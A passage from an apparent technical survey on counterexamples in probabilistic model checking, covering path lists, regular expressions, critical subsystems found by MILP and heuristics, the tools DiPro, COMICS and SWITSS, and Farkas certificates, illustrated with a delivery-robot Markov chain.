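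For each state, the recursive algorithm keeps a set of candidate paths, with at most one per predecessor. The robot's crash state has the predecessors s1 and s2, so the first candidates are the best path through each, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.025. The algorithm outputs the first and replaces it with the next-best path through s1. To find that path, it applies the same procedure to s1 and finds that the second-best way to get there includes one return to the start. The candidates now have probabilities 0.025 and 0.01, so the algorithm next outputs the path through the hall.

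Both algorithms need the whole graph in memory before they start. K⁎ (Aljazzar and Leue, 2011) generates parts of the graph only when the search needs them. This helps when each new state requires a query to a slow policy, such as a language model. A list of violating paths whose total probability exceeds λ proves the violation, even if the program has built only a fraction of the chain. But no such list can show that a policy meets the requirement.

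K⁎ can also use a heuristic that estimates the remaining distance from a state to t. Ábrahám and colleagues require the heuristic to be admissible, meaning that it never overestimates this distance. Equivalently, it must never underestimate the probability of the most probable remaining path. If every crash is at least d steps away and no transition has a probability above 0.9, then −d · log 0.9 is an admissible estimate. An estimate of 0 is always admissible but gives the search no guidance. If the heuristic estimated the distance from s1 to the crash as 5 when it is actually 1.609, the path through the passage would appear to have length 5.693, and the search could return the path through the hall first. The paths it returned would still be genuine, and a total probability above λ would still prove the violation, but the list might no longer be a smallest counterexample.

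K⁎ loses part of its advantage on an MDP without a fixed policy, because computing the worst policy first requires the whole model in memory, and searching the MDP directly produces paths that may belong to different policies. In an example from Ábrahám and colleagues with λ = 0.75, the two most probable paths have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. Their sum exceeds λ, but they can't be combined because they require different actions on the first visit to the same state. Aljazzar and Leue store the paths in a tree that records the action chosen at each point. The value of a choice is the maximum over the actions, and the value of an action is the sum over its outcomes. After eight paths, the tree contains three compatible ones with a total probability of 0.76. The policy that produces them must depend on history, because it takes different actions on different visits to the initial state.

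### Crashes within a deadline

For a requirement such as "the probability of a crash within h steps is at most λ", only paths with at most h steps count. Dijkstra's algorithm can then fail because it keeps only the most probable path to each state, and that path may be too long. Suppose a robot can reach a ledge directly with probability 0.1 or by a three-step detour with probability 0.7. If only a fall within two steps violates the requirement, the detour is too long, but Dijkstra's algorithm would keep it and discard the direct path.

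Han and colleagues instead use the Bellman–Ford algorithm. To find the best path to a state in at most h steps, it extends the best paths that reach the state's predecessors in at most h − 1 steps and keeps the best result. The running time grows as h · m. To find further paths, they add the step limit to Jiménez and Marzal's algorithm, which then stores a separate ranking for each state and number of remaining steps. They knew of no earlier algorithm for ranking paths under a step limit.

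With a deadline of two steps, the robot has two violating paths, and with four steps it has four. A deadline leaves finitely many paths, so even a strict bound has a finite counterexample. A limit on another quantity, such as energy, can be much harder to handle. If transitions use different amounts of energy, even finding the most probable path within the limit is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known.

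### How long the lists become

The robot's list is short because returns to the start are rare and the threshold is well below 5/36. Han and colleagues give a chain in which the run returns to the start with probability 0.99 in each round and otherwise reaches the target. Each path has one more loop than the previous one. They report that a threshold of 0.9999 requires 689 paths, but their formula gives 689 for a threshold of 0.999 and 918 for 0.9999.

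Their larger case study is a leader-election protocol. N processes in a ring each pick a random number from 1 to K, and the process with the highest unique number becomes the leader. If no number is unique, they start a new round. The bad event in the formula is the election of a leader, even though this is the desired outcome. The researchers put an upper bound on its probability so that they could count the paths.

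There are K^N ways for the processes to pick. Let W be the number of ways in which no number is unique. A path that elects a leader in round R consists of R − 1 failures and one success, so there are

W^(R−1) · (K^N − W)

such paths. For four processes and eight numbers, K^N is 4,096 and W is 176. The first round has 3,920 successful paths, each with probability 1/4,096, and the second has 689,920. A threshold of 0.5 therefore needs 2,049 paths, all equally probable and different only in the numbers picked. A threshold of 0.99 needs 557,044. In the researchers' own runs with four processes, the lists grew to millions of paths.

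Because W is at most K^N, the number of paths in round R is at most K^(N·R), which is exponential in the product of N and R. Han and colleagues call this growth doubly exponential because W is already exponential in the parameters and the formula raises it to the power R − 1, but the term normally means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Even with this bound, the list can be too long to store or read.

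### Folding loops into regular expressions

Many of these paths are the same route with a different number of loops. Han and colleagues represent them with regular expressions, a notation in which a vertical bar means "or" and a star means "any number of times, including none". All of the robot's crashes fit into one line:

`s0 (s1 s0)* (s1 crash | s2 crash)`

In an expression, probabilities multiply for parts in sequence and add for alternatives. A starred part contributes 1/(1 − q), where q is the probability of one repetition. The robot's loop contributes 10/9, so the whole expression has probability 10/9 · 0.125, or exactly 5/36. A finite expression can therefore refute the requirement "strictly below 5/36", which no finite list of paths can do.

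To construct an expression, the algorithm finds the most probable path and removes the states along it one at a time. When it removes a state, it connects the state's predecessors directly to its successors and labels each new connection with the expression for the routes it replaces. Each expression that leads from start to target is a branch of the counterexample, and the algorithm stops when the branches' total probability exceeds λ. For the robot with λ = 0.1, it starts with the path through the passage and removes s1 and then s0, which gives the branch `s0 (s1 s0)* s1 crash`, with probability 10/9 · 0.1, or about 0.111. This exceeds λ, so the counterexample has a single branch, and all of its crashes happen in the passage.

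The order in which the algorithm removes states affects the resulting expression. In one of the paper's examples, one order gives a single short branch and another gives two branches that are harder to read. No efficient method can guarantee an expression close to the shortest possible length, so the algorithm relies on rules of thumb. When the property has a deadline, a starred loop also covers paths that exceed it, so the program has to calculate the probability for each path length separately, which takes a lot of computation.

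For leader election, the expression has K^N + 4 symbols, or 4,100 in the case above. It is much shorter than the list but still includes every way of picking the numbers. If the program first merges states that behave identically (bisimulation minimisation), the expression has six symbols for any N and K and describes repeated failure followed by success.

Han and colleagues also tried the method on Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a web request by passing it among the members of a group. The sender loses anonymity if a dishonest member observes it twice. With two honest members and one dishonest one, merging reduced the chain from 77 states to 34. The resulting expression describes two observations by the dishonest member, with any number of honest deliveries before each. Its probability is 0.274, which matches the model checker's result. The most probable single path has probability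 1/9.

### When a path list helps with debugging

The robot's list is useful because the first path accounts for 72% of the crash probability and the first two for 90%. An engineer can replay the first path in a simulator and see the policy choose the short route and then drive fast through the passage. Lists also work better when deadlines are short, because short deadlines exclude the long paths that differ only in their loops.

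The most probable paths can also mislead an engineer about what to repair. Andrés and colleagues describe a chain with two branches and a threshold of 0.5. The six most probable paths all take the left branch and differ only in the number of loops, but that branch has a total probability of 0.4. The right branch has a total probability of 0.6, spread over so many paths that the most probable one ranks seventh. An engineer who made the left branch completely safe would still have a violation.

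The ranking also depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. Suppose the modeller splits the robot's hall into 50 equally likely cells without changing the policy or the danger. The path with probability 0.025 becomes 50 paths with probability 0.0005 each. The smallest counterexample for λ = 0.1 now consists of the paths with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01, and no longer includes the hall. Merging equivalent states before the search fixes this, and in the Crowds experiments it also raised the total probability for a given number of paths.

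Andrés and colleagues shorten the list by grouping paths that differ only inside loops. They replace each set of mutually reachable states with direct transitions from its entrances to its exits, then list paths in the resulting loop-free chain. For the robot, s0 and s1 form such a set. A run leaves it by crashing in the passage with probability 1/9 or by entering the hall with probability 5/9. The list then has two entries, 1/9 for the passage and 1/36 for the hall, which add up to 5/36. To keep each entry readable, the method shows the user the most probable original path from that group.

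If nearly all states in a chain can reach one another, this grouping may leave a single entry with probability close to 1. Andrés and colleagues argue that even this can be informative, because it suggests that the modeller forgot a transition to safety, while a long list would leave open the possibility that one number is wrong. Policies that move around a grid often produce such chains. If the fault lies inside the loops, neither a list of paths nor a single grouped entry will locate it, so it is better to output a small part of the model that contains the loops.

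## Finding a small part of the model that already breaks the requirement

Verification researchers call such a part a critical subsystem. A subsystem of a Markov chain contains the initial state, at least one bad state and any number of other states, together with the transitions between them, which keep their original probabilities. Transitions that leave the subsystem are removed, so the probabilities of a state's remaining transitions may add up to less than 1. The subsystem is critical if the probability of reaching a bad state inside it is greater than λ.

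In the robot's chain, the states s0, s1 and crash form a critical subsystem for λ = 0.1. The start loses its transition to the hall, and the passage loses its transition to the goal. Two equations remain:

p(s0) = 0.5 · p(s1)

p(s1) = 0.2 + 0.2 · p(s0)

Their solution is p(s0) = 1/9 and p(s1) = 2/9. Since 1/9 is about 0.111, the three states violate the requirement even without the hall. Every crashing run inside the subsystem is also a crashing run of the full chain, with the same probability. Removing states therefore cannot raise the crash probability, so if the subsystem's crash probability is above λ, the full chain's is too.

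The smallest set of paths for the same threshold passes through the hall. The subsystem can leave the hall out because the loop between s0 and s1 gives it all the paths described by the regular expression `s0 (s1 s0)* s1 crash`. The subsystem includes each of the loop's states only once, however often a run goes around the loop.

"Minimal" and "smallest" mean the same for subsystems as for sets of paths, except that size is measured in states instead of paths. Ábrahám and colleagues point out that a smallest subsystem does not always give a smallest set of paths, and the robot is an example of this.

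A subsystem compactly represents paths that repeat the same states, but it helps little with many parallel alternatives. In leader election with four processes and eight numbers, a threshold of 0.5 required 2,049 paths, and the smallest subsystem that Jansen found has 6,157 of the chain's 12,302 states.

### Computing a smallest subsystem

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can find a smallest critical subsystem. It has two variables for each state s. The variable x_s is 1 if the subsystem contains s and 0 if it does not. The variable p_s lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability of reaching a bad state from s inside the subsystem. Before setting up the program, the engineer removes all states that the initial state cannot reach or that cannot reach a bad state. The solver then minimises

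−½ · p_init + Σ x_s

under four constraints:

1. For every bad state, p_s = x_s. A bad state counts as reached only if it is in the subsystem.
2. For every other state, p_s ≤ x_s. A state outside the subsystem contributes nothing.
3. For every other state, p_s ≤ Σ P(s, s′) · p_s′, where the sum runs over the successors s′. This is the usual weighted average, with an inequality in place of the equation.
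4. For the initial state, p_init > λ.

The third constraint must be an inequality because a state outside the subsystem must have the value 0 even if its successors have positive values. The inequality allows p_s to be lower than the true probability in the subsystem but never higher, so any solution with p_init > λ proves a violation.

For the robot, the program is:

```
minimise  -1/2 p_s0 + x_s0 + x_s1 + x_s2 + x_crash

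p_crash = x_crash
p_s0 <= x_s0      p_s0 <= 0.5 p_s1 + 0.5 p_s2
p_s1 <= x_s1      p_s1 <= 0.2 p_crash + 0.2 p_s0
p_s2 <= x_s2      p_s2 <= 0.05 p_crash
p_s0 > 0.1
```

The optimum has x_s0 = x_s1 = x_crash = 1 and x_s2 = 0, with p_s0 = 1/9 and p_s1 = 2/9. The objective is 3 − 1/18, or about 2.94. Including the hall would raise it to 4 − 5/72, or about 3.93.

The term −½ · p_init makes the solver choose the subsystem with the highest probability among those of equal size. Its value is never below −½, so a higher probability cannot offset an extra state. With λ = 0.02, for example, both {s0, s1, crash} and {s0, s2, crash} are critical, with probabilities 1/9 and 0.025, so the solver chooses the first. Like a short list of paths, a smallest subsystem may not contain every cause of the violation, and here it leaves out the one through s2.

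Skipping the first step, removing irrelevant states, produces a wrong answer without an error message. The goal state leads only to itself, so its third constraint would be p_goal ≤ p_goal, which allows p_goal to be 1. The solver would return {s0, s2, goal} with a supposed crash probability of 0.475, although this subsystem contains no crash.

The strict inequality in the fourth constraint causes a smaller problem. Solvers generally accept only "at least" and "at most", so the programmer has to write p_init ≥ λ + ε for some small ε. If ε were 0.02 for the robot, the required probability would be at least 0.12. The three-state subsystem falls short of that, so the program would return all four states.

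### When the policy is not fixed

The program above applies to a policy that the engineer wants to diagnose. To find out whether any policy in an MDP breaks the requirement, the solver must also choose the policy. Computing the worst policy first and then minimising its chain is simpler, but it can miss the smallest subsystem. Suppose the robot had a third route, through a row of 50 rooms, that ended in a crash with probability 0.2 and otherwise at the goal. The worst policy would take this route, and its only critical subsystem would have 52 states. Under a different policy, the three states s0, s1 and crash would still form a critical subsystem.

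Ábrahám and colleagues therefore add a variable σ_s,a for each state and action, which is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s. In every selected state that is not bad, exactly one of these variables must be 1. The third constraint now appears once for each action. For s0 it becomes:

p_s0 ≤ (1 − σ_s0,short) + 0.5 · p_s1 + 0.5 · p_s2

p_s0 ≤ (1 − σ_s0,long) + p_s2

If the policy does not choose an action, the term in brackets is 1 and the inequality holds automatically, so only the chosen action limits p_s0. For the robot's MDP, the solver again returns the states s0, s1 and crash, with the actions short and fast.

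A policy that can loop for ever causes the same problem as the goal state. Suppose the robot could also wait in s0, which leaves it there with probability 1. If the policy chose to wait, the constraint would be p_s0 ≤ p_s0, and the solver could set p_s0 to 1. It would then return s0 alone as a critical subsystem, although a robot that waits for ever never crashes. Removing s0 beforehand would not work, because other actions in that state do lead to a crash.

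Ábrahám and colleagues call a state problematic if some policy can avoid all bad states forever from there. If the chosen action in such a state leads only to problematic states, additional constraints require the solver to mark at least one successor inside the subsystem. They also require the state to have a smaller number than its marked successor. The numbers rise along the marked transitions, so these transitions cannot form a cycle and must eventually lead out of the problematic states. When the robot waits in s0, its only possible successor is s0, whose number would have to be smaller than itself. This rules out the false solution. The robot's original MDP does not need these constraints, because every available action leaves some risk of a crash.

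Another solution is to preprocess the model so that no policy can loop for ever. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) does this by merging groups of states in which a policy could stay indefinitely. Its program does not need the numbering, but each merged group counts as one state in the subsystems it finds.

### How hard it is to find the minimum

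Deciding whether a model has a critical subsystem with at most a given number of states is NP-complete. Chadha and Viswanathan proved this for MDPs in 2010. The question stayed open for Markov chains until Funke and colleagues proved the same result, even for chains without cycles.

Their proof uses the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to one another. Funke and colleagues turn a graph with n vertices into a Markov chain as follows:

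- The initial state leads to a state for each vertex, with probability 1/n.
- Each vertex state leads to a state for each of the vertex's edges, again with probability 1/n.
- Each edge state leads to the target with probability 1.
- All remaining probability goes to a state from which the target is unreachable.

Every path to the target goes through one vertex and one of its edges, and has probability 1/n². A clique of k vertices has k(k − 1)/2 edges, and each edge lies on two paths, one through each of its vertices. The corresponding subsystem therefore contains k(k − 1) paths and has probability k(k − 1)/n². Any subsystem that reaches this probability needs at least k(k − 1)/2 edge states, because an edge state lies on at most two paths. If it has the same number of states as the clique's subsystem, at most k of them can be vertex states. Funke and colleagues show by counting that the probability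 is then high enough only if the vertices form a clique.

A square graph with four vertices illustrates the case k = 3. The subsystem must reach a probability of 6/16 with six vertex and edge states in total. The square contains no triangle, so the best choice of six states gives only 5/16. Adding a diagonal creates a triangle and raises the best probability to 6/16. An algorithm that always found minimal subsystems efficiently would therefore also find cliques efficiently.

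The shared edge states make the problem difficult, because the value of including one depends on which vertices the subsystem contains. Funke and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for tree-shaped chains, where every state has only one predecessor. The algorithm works up from the leaves and records, for each state, the highest probability that a subsystem of each possible size can achieve below it.

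The theorem also concerns only the worst-case difficulty of finding a guaranteed minimum. A solver may still find the minimum quickly in a particular chain, and the theorem doesn't apply to algorithms that look for a small subsystem without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. Checking that a proposed subsystem is critical is always easy, because it only requires solving linear equations.

### Growing a subsystem until it is critical

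Heuristic methods start with a very small subsystem and add states until the probability exceeds λ. They differ in how they choose the next states.

Extended best-first search (XBF), by Aljazzar and Leue, explores the chain from the initial state and does not need the whole chain in memory. For each state s that it discovers, it calculates a score g(s) · h(s). The first factor is the probability of the best path to s found so far, and the second estimates the probability of the best path from s to a bad state. If nothing is known about the remaining path, h is 1 everywhere. The search then repeats these steps:

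1. Take the discovered state with the highest score and find its successors.
2. Store every transition found, including those into states that the search already knows. If a better path to a known state appears, raise its score and examine it again if necessary.
3. When the search reaches a bad state or a state of the current subsystem, add all discovered states from which that state is reachable.
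4. Stop when the subsystem is critical.

The third step brings in loops and alternative routes that a single path would miss.

The other two methods search for the most probable paths. Global search lists violating paths from most to least probable, as for a path-based counterexample, but adds their states to a subsystem, together with all transitions between those states. It stops when the subsystem is critical, which may happen long before the listed paths alone would be enough. For the robot, the first path gives the states s0, s1 and crash. This path has probability 0.1, but the subsystem also contains the transition from the passage back to the start, so its probability of a crash is 1/9.

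Local search begins with the same path. It then looks for the most probable connection that leaves the current subsystem and returns to it through new states. This connection need not begin at the initial state or end in a bad state.

Ábrahám and colleagues compare the two searches on a chain with nine states, where s0 is the initial state, s3 is a bad state and λ is 0.4. Both begin with the path s0, s1, s3, which has probability 0.25.

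| | Global search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Next path | s0, s5, s6, s3 (0.125) | s1, s2, s1 (0.25) |
| Probability of the subsystem | 0.375 | 5/12, about 0.417 |
| Next path | s0, s2, s1, s3 (0.0625) | none needed |
| Probability of the subsystem | 13/24, about 0.542 | |
| Final number of states | 6 | 4 |

Local search finds a detour from s1 through s2 back to s1, where the run has another chance to reach s3. Adding s2 also adds a direct transition from s0 to s2. Global search finds s2 only after adding s5 and s6, which are then unnecessary. The four states that local search selects are the smallest possible subsystem, as Ábrahám and colleagues' MILP solution for the same chain confirms.

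A simple cleanup can shrink the result of the global search. It deletes each state in turn, recomputes the probability, and puts the state back if the probability is no longer above λ. Here, this removes s5 and s6 and leaves the same four states. Every remaining state is then needed, because a state that was needed when tested is still needed after later deletions. The result may still not be minimal, since a smaller subsystem might exist elsewhere in the chain.

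Recomputing the probability after every new path takes time, so implementations usually recompute it only after several paths or once the subsystem has reached a certain size. In chains with many nested loops, global search may also find many paths in a row that contain no new states. Jansen found that local search works better for such chains, while global search works better for chains without cycles, where each of its steps takes less computation.

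### DiPro and COMICS

Two public tools implement these methods. DiPro (Aljazzar, Leue and colleagues, 2011) contains XBF and several path searches. COMICS (Jansen, Ábrahám and colleagues, *The COMICS Tool*, 2012) contains global and local search. It can also collapse groups of mutually reachable states and show a subsystem of the simplified chain. The user then expands only the groups that look interesting, and COMICS searches again with those groups expanded.

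For his 2015 thesis, Jansen ran both tools and an exact MILP on the same models, with limits of one hour and 4 GB of memory. Crowds is the anonymity protocol from the previous section. In contract signing, two parties exchange commitments, and the bad event is one of them gaining an unfair advantage. Each entry in the last four columns gives the size of the subsystem and the time to find it.

| Model | States | λ | DiPro, XBF | COMICS, global | COMICS, local | Exact MILP |
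|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | 3,515 | 0.23 | 2,669, 12 s | 1,071, 0.5 s | 900, 1.4 s | 732, 2.9 s |
| Crowds | 18,817 | 0.4 | 10,793, 93 s | 5,248, 15 s | 3,260, 49 s | over 1 h |
| Contract signing | 33,790 | 0.5 | 13,311, 1,183 s | 6,822, 0.07 s | 6,657, 11 s | 6,656, 0.06 s |
| Contract signing | 1,654,782 | 0.48 | over 1 h | 354,825, 218 s | out of memory | 353,931, 4.5 s |
| Leader election | 458,847 | 0.5 | over 1 h | 229,431, 587 s | out of memory | 229,389, 434 s |

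The exact method was not always the slowest. It solved the contract-signing model, which has 1.65 million states, in 4.5 seconds, almost fifty times faster than global search. But it failed to finish within an hour on a leader-election model with only 782 states, so the number of states evidently does not reliably predict the solver's running time.

Extra constraints that rule out only non-optimal solutions can make the solver much faster. One such constraint requires every selected state that is not bad to have a selected successor. With the best combination of these constraints, Jansen's solver finished the 782-state model in 0.13 seconds. He could not always predict which combination would work, and recommends trying them all on a small version of the model first.

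For MDPs, the results were even less regular. In a model of a wireless network with 28,597 states, the solver found a minimal subsystem of seven states in 0.18 seconds. It did not finish in an hour on a variant with one more state, a much lower probability of the bad event and a lower threshold, or on a 528-state model of a protocol for reaching agreement between two processes.

An unfinished run can still be useful, because the solver keeps its best subsystem so far and a lower bound on the minimum. For the larger Crowds model, the lower bound after an hour was 2,298 states. Local search had found a subsystem with 3,260 states in 49 seconds, which is at most 42% larger than the minimum. Ábrahám and colleagues report that the solver often finds a minimal subsystem within seconds and spends the rest of the time proving that nothing smaller exists.

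The size of the subsystem also depends on the threshold λ. In an earlier test by Jansen and colleagues, local search on the smaller Crowds model returned 182 states for λ = 0.15 and 900 for λ = 0.23. The total probability in this model is 0.235, so the second subsystem has to contain nearly all of it. Similarly, in the robot example, three states are enough for λ = 0.1, but λ = 0.12 requires all four.

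The same test included Crowds models with 485,941 and 1,058,353 states. Global search found subsystems of about 5,250 states for both, in under 20 seconds. Local search took 41 minutes on the first model and returned 6,368 states, so it does not always produce the smaller subsystem. It exceeded two hours on the second model. Jansen and colleagues report that DiPro gave a wrong result for both models.

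All these comparisons come from the developers of COMICS, who had a reason to examine its competitors closely. DiPro's disadvantage in subsystem size is also partly due to its design. It builds the chain as it searches, so it has less information about the chain, but this approach can help when the chain is too large to build in full. In 2019, Funke and colleagues, who worked on neither tool, tested the exact method with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. It ran out of time on almost all their Markov chains and most of their MDPs. COMICS usually finished, but took longer as the threshold λ increased. Funke and colleagues' own heuristic, based on linear programming, took about the same time for every threshold.

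In 2014, Ábrahám and colleagues called DiPro and COMICS the only publicly available tools for probabilistic counterexamples, and regretted that the mainstream model checkers did not yet include such methods. Storm now includes them, which makes it the safest starting point for new work. DiPro and COMICS are more than a decade old, so they are worth testing first on a chain with a known answer, such as the robot's chain, where the expected result is three states and probability 1/9.

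### Choosing between exact and heuristic search

If the aim is to understand why a policy fails, a heuristic followed by the cleanup is usually enough. An engineer can read 900 states about as easily as 732, and most would want to group either set by the values of its variables first. Local search is the better first choice for policies that often return to earlier states, such as those that move around a grid. Global search suits chains that mostly move forward, for instance because the state includes the time or a shrinking budget. If each new state requires a slow query to the policy, XBF can avoid building the whole chain. For chains too large for any of these methods, global and local search have versions that use decision diagrams.

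Exact search is worth the time when the minimum size of a failing subsystem matters. An engineer might want to know whether ten states are enough to break the requirement, or whether a new version of the policy fails in a simpler way than the old one. The engineer cannot settle the second question by comparing two heuristic results, because the difference in size may come from the search. It makes sense to give the solver a time limit and report the lower bound on the size along with the best subsystem found. If the bound is close to that subsystem's size, proving the subsystem minimal would add little.

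The engineer can check whether a particular state is indispensable without either kind of search, by deleting it from the full chain and computing the probability again. If the probability falls to λ or below, every critical subsystem must contain that state. Deleting the passage, s1, lowers the robot's crash probability to 0.025, so every critical subsystem for λ = 0.1 contains s1. Without the hall, the probability is still 1/9, which is above 0.1, so the hall is not indispensable.

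## Checking a counterexample without trusting the tool that produced it

The program that computes a critical subsystem can contain errors. In the tests by Jansen and colleagues, DiPro returned a wrong result for two models. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: ordinary bugs, algorithms that are unsound without their designers knowing it, rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and faults in external software such as commercial solvers. A customer who was promised that the delivery robot meets its requirement, or a developer whose policy fails the check, may therefore want a certificate, which is a proof they can verify without the same software.

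A list of violating paths is already a certificate of this kind. The recipient multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results, but the list may contain millions of paths. A subsystem is much smaller, but the recipient must solve a system of equations to check whether its probability exceeds λ. Funke and colleagues point out that this is as hard as checking the full model, so they hardly regard a subsystem as a certificate. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) observe in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* that a policy has the same weakness, because the recipient must compute its probability in the induced chain. The solution is to supply a few additional numbers so that the recipient only has to compare values, without solving any equations.

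### Proving that a policy is safe enough

Suppose that the robot takes the short route but drives slowly through the passage, and that its developer claims a crash probability of at most 0.08. As proof, the developer supplies the vector z = (0.08, 0.1, 0.05), with one number each for s0, s1 and s2. The recipient checks that every number is at least the weighted average over the next states, where a crash counts as 1 and the goal as 0:

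0.08 ≥ 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.075

0.1 ≥ 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.08 = 0.066

0.05 ≥ 0.05

These three comparisons prove the claim. Value iteration starts from 0 in these states, which is below z. If its values are at most z before a round, the new averages are at most the averages on the right, which are at most z. The values therefore never rise above z, and neither does their limit, the true crash probability. The proof doesn't require computing that probability, which is 1/18, or about 0.056.

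The developer can't raise the numbers arbitrarily. The vector (0.08, 0.12, 0.05) is also above the true probabilities in every state, but it fails the first comparison because 0.5 · 0.12 + 0.5 · 0.05 is 0.085, which is more than 0.08. The claim may still be true when a check fails, but this vector doesn't prove it.

For an MDP, the same comparison has to hold for every action. Let b(s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s directly to a bad state, and T(s, a, t) the probability that it leads to another state t. The largest crash probabilities are then the solution of a linear program:

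minimise Σ z(s), subject to z(s) ≥ b(s, a) + Σₜ T(s, a, t) · z(t) for every state s and action a.

Every vector that satisfies the constraints is an upper bound on the crash probabilities, and the solver looks for the lowest one.

### Proving a violation

A violation means that no vector satisfying these constraints has z(s0) ≤ λ. Farkas' lemma (1902) provides a way to prove that no such vector exists. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. Funke and colleagues applied the lemma to MDPs and call the vectors of multipliers Farkas certificates.

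For the original policy (short, fast, direct), the constraints are:

z(s0) ≥ 0.5 · z(s1) + 0.5 · z(s2)

z(s1) ≥ 0.2 + 0.2 · z(s0)

z(s2) ≥ 0.05

The certificate is y = (10/9, 5/9, 0). Multiplying the first line by 10/9 and the second by 5/9 and adding them gives

10/9 · z(s0) + 5/9 · z(s1) ≥ 5/9 · z(s1) + 5/9 · z(s2) + 1/9 + 1/9 · z(s0).

The z(s1) terms cancel, leaving z(s0) ≥ 1/9 + 5/9 · z(s2), which is at least 1/9. The true crash probabilities satisfy the constraints, so the robot crashes with probability at least 1/9, which is more than 0.1.

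The recipient doesn't need to repeat this algebra. Four comparisons are enough:

y(s0) ≤ 1 + 0.2 · y(s1), which is 10/9 ≤ 10/9

y(s1) ≤ 0.5 · y(s0), which is 5/9 ≤ 5/9

y(s2) ≤ 0.5 · y(s0), which is 0 ≤ 5/9

0.2 · y(s1) + 0.05 · y(s2) = 1/9 > 0.1

One can read y(s) as an expected number of visits to s. The robot starts in s0 once and sometimes returns to it from the passage, and it cannot visit a state more often than it arrives there. The last line converts expected visits into expected crashes. Only s0 and s1 have non-zero entries, and together with the crash state they form the critical subsystem from the previous section.

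Funke and colleagues derive four conditions in this way. In the table, avg(s, a) is b(s, a) + Σₜ T(s, a, t) · z(t). The expected number of arrivals at s, written in(s), is the sum of y(t, a) · T(t, a, s) over all states t and actions a, plus 1 if s is the initial state.

| Claim about the crash probability | Certificate | Condition | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most λ under every policy | z(s) | z(s) ≥ avg(s, a) for all s and a | z(s0) ≤ λ |
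| at least λ under every policy | z(s) | z(s) ≤ avg(s, a) for all s and a | z(s0) ≥ λ |
| at least λ under some policy | y(s, a) ≥ 0 | Σₐ y(s, a) ≤ in(s) for all s | Σ y(s, a) · b(s, a) ≥ λ |
| at most λ under some policy | y(s, a) ≥ 0 | Σₐ y(s, a) ≥ in(s) for all s | Σ y(s, a) · b(s, a) ≤ λ |

For claims with "more than" or "less than", the inequality in the last column becomes strict. A certificate from the first row proves that an MDP meets a safety requirement, and one from the strict version of the third row proves that it does not. The other two rows concern the smallest crash probability. Whenever one of the claims is true, a certificate for it exists. A Markov chain has only one policy, so both kinds of certificate are available, and z = (1/9, 2/9, 0) proves the robot's violation just as y does.

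The four conditions assume that, under any policy, every run eventually reaches either a bad state or a state from which no bad state is reachable.

### From zeros to small subsystems

The robot's certificate contains a zero exactly where the subsystem omits a state. Funke and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For a fixed λ, the certificates for "at least λ" form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and corners. For any set of state-action pairs, the subsystem that keeps only those pairs reaches a bad state with probability at least λ under some policy if and only if the polytope contains a point whose non-zero entries all belong to the set. If such a point exists, at least one corner of the polytope also has this property.

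A smallest subsystem therefore corresponds to a corner with as many zeros as possible. In an MDP, such a corner also determines a policy, because exactly one action in each remaining state has a non-zero value. The same theorem holds for the z certificates and for subsystems that reach a bad state with probability at least λ under every policy.

This turns the search for a small subsystem into a problem of geometry, though not an easier one, since finding the minimum is NP-complete. Funke and colleagues tried listing all corners, but this did not scale well with the number of states. They then developed a heuristic that uses only ordinary linear programs, which solvers handle much faster than mixed-integer ones:

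1. Give every entry of the certificate the weight 1 and find the point of the polytope with the smallest weighted sum.
2. Replace each weight with 1 divided by the entry just found, or with a very large number if the entry was zero.
3. Solve the program again with the new weights, and repeat if necessary.

A small entry gets a large weight, so the next round tends to push it to zero. For the robot, take z certificates for a crash probability of at least 0.11. In the first round, several points have the same sum, and the solver may return (0.11, 0.17, 0.05), which includes the hall. The new weights are then about 9.1, 5.9 and 20. The hall's entry now has the largest weight, and the second round returns (0.11, 0.22, 0), which leaves the hall out.

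### Experiments with the heuristic

Funke and colleagues compared this heuristic with COMICS on two families of Markov chains, the Crowds protocol and a protocol for transferring files over an unreliable connection. Each run had a 100 GB memory limit. On a file-transfer model with 15,875 states, COMICS's local search reported an error from λ = 0.000021 upwards, and its global search ran out of memory at 0.000026. The heuristic needed less than 200 MB.

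For a Markov chain, the heuristic can search either the y or the z polytope, and the choice affects the size of the subsystem. The z version found smaller subsystems for Crowds, and the y version did for file transfer. The better version outperformed COMICS in both cases, but Funke and colleagues could not predict which version would do better, so it makes sense to run both. The heuristic's second round noticeably reduced the number of states, and later rounds reduced it little further.

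The MDP experiments used a protocol for reaching agreement between processes (528 states) and one for sharing a data channel (36,850 states). The heuristic always finished within five minutes. Its subsystems were at least as small as the best that the exact method found within its 30-minute limit, except for the maximal probability in the smaller model.

Subsystems that prove a high probability under every policy tended to include almost the whole model, because they have to contain the relevant runs of all policies. A much smaller part of the model was often enough to show that some policy violates a requirement.

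The heuristic also sometimes produced a larger subsystem when λ was lowered, although any subsystem valid for the higher threshold is also valid for the lower one. An engineer can get around this by also trying a few higher thresholds and keeping the smallest subsystem.

In *SWITSS*, Jantsch, Harder and colleagues (2020) turned the prototype into a public tool that computes subsystems, outputs their certificates and checks certificates in a separate module. They also tried new starting weights. One version gives states that the chain rarely visits a high weight from the first round. This produced smaller subsystems for both Markov chains they tested, but results for MDPs were mixed. Each time below is the longest that five rounds took across all thresholds and starting weights.

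| Model | Type | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | Markov chain | 27,849 | 192 s |
| File transfer | Markov chain | 31,749 | 366 s |
| Agreement protocol | MDP | 786 | 3.5 s |
| Shared data channel | MDP | 66,720 | 513 s |

The exact method reached its 20-minute limit on all four models, so nobody knows how far these subsystems are from the minimum. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (2021) later added another exact algorithm to SWITSS, for Markov chains that divide into a sequence of small blocks. The paper tested this algorithm on file-transfer models with 151 to 1,591 states.

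### Certificates that are almost correct

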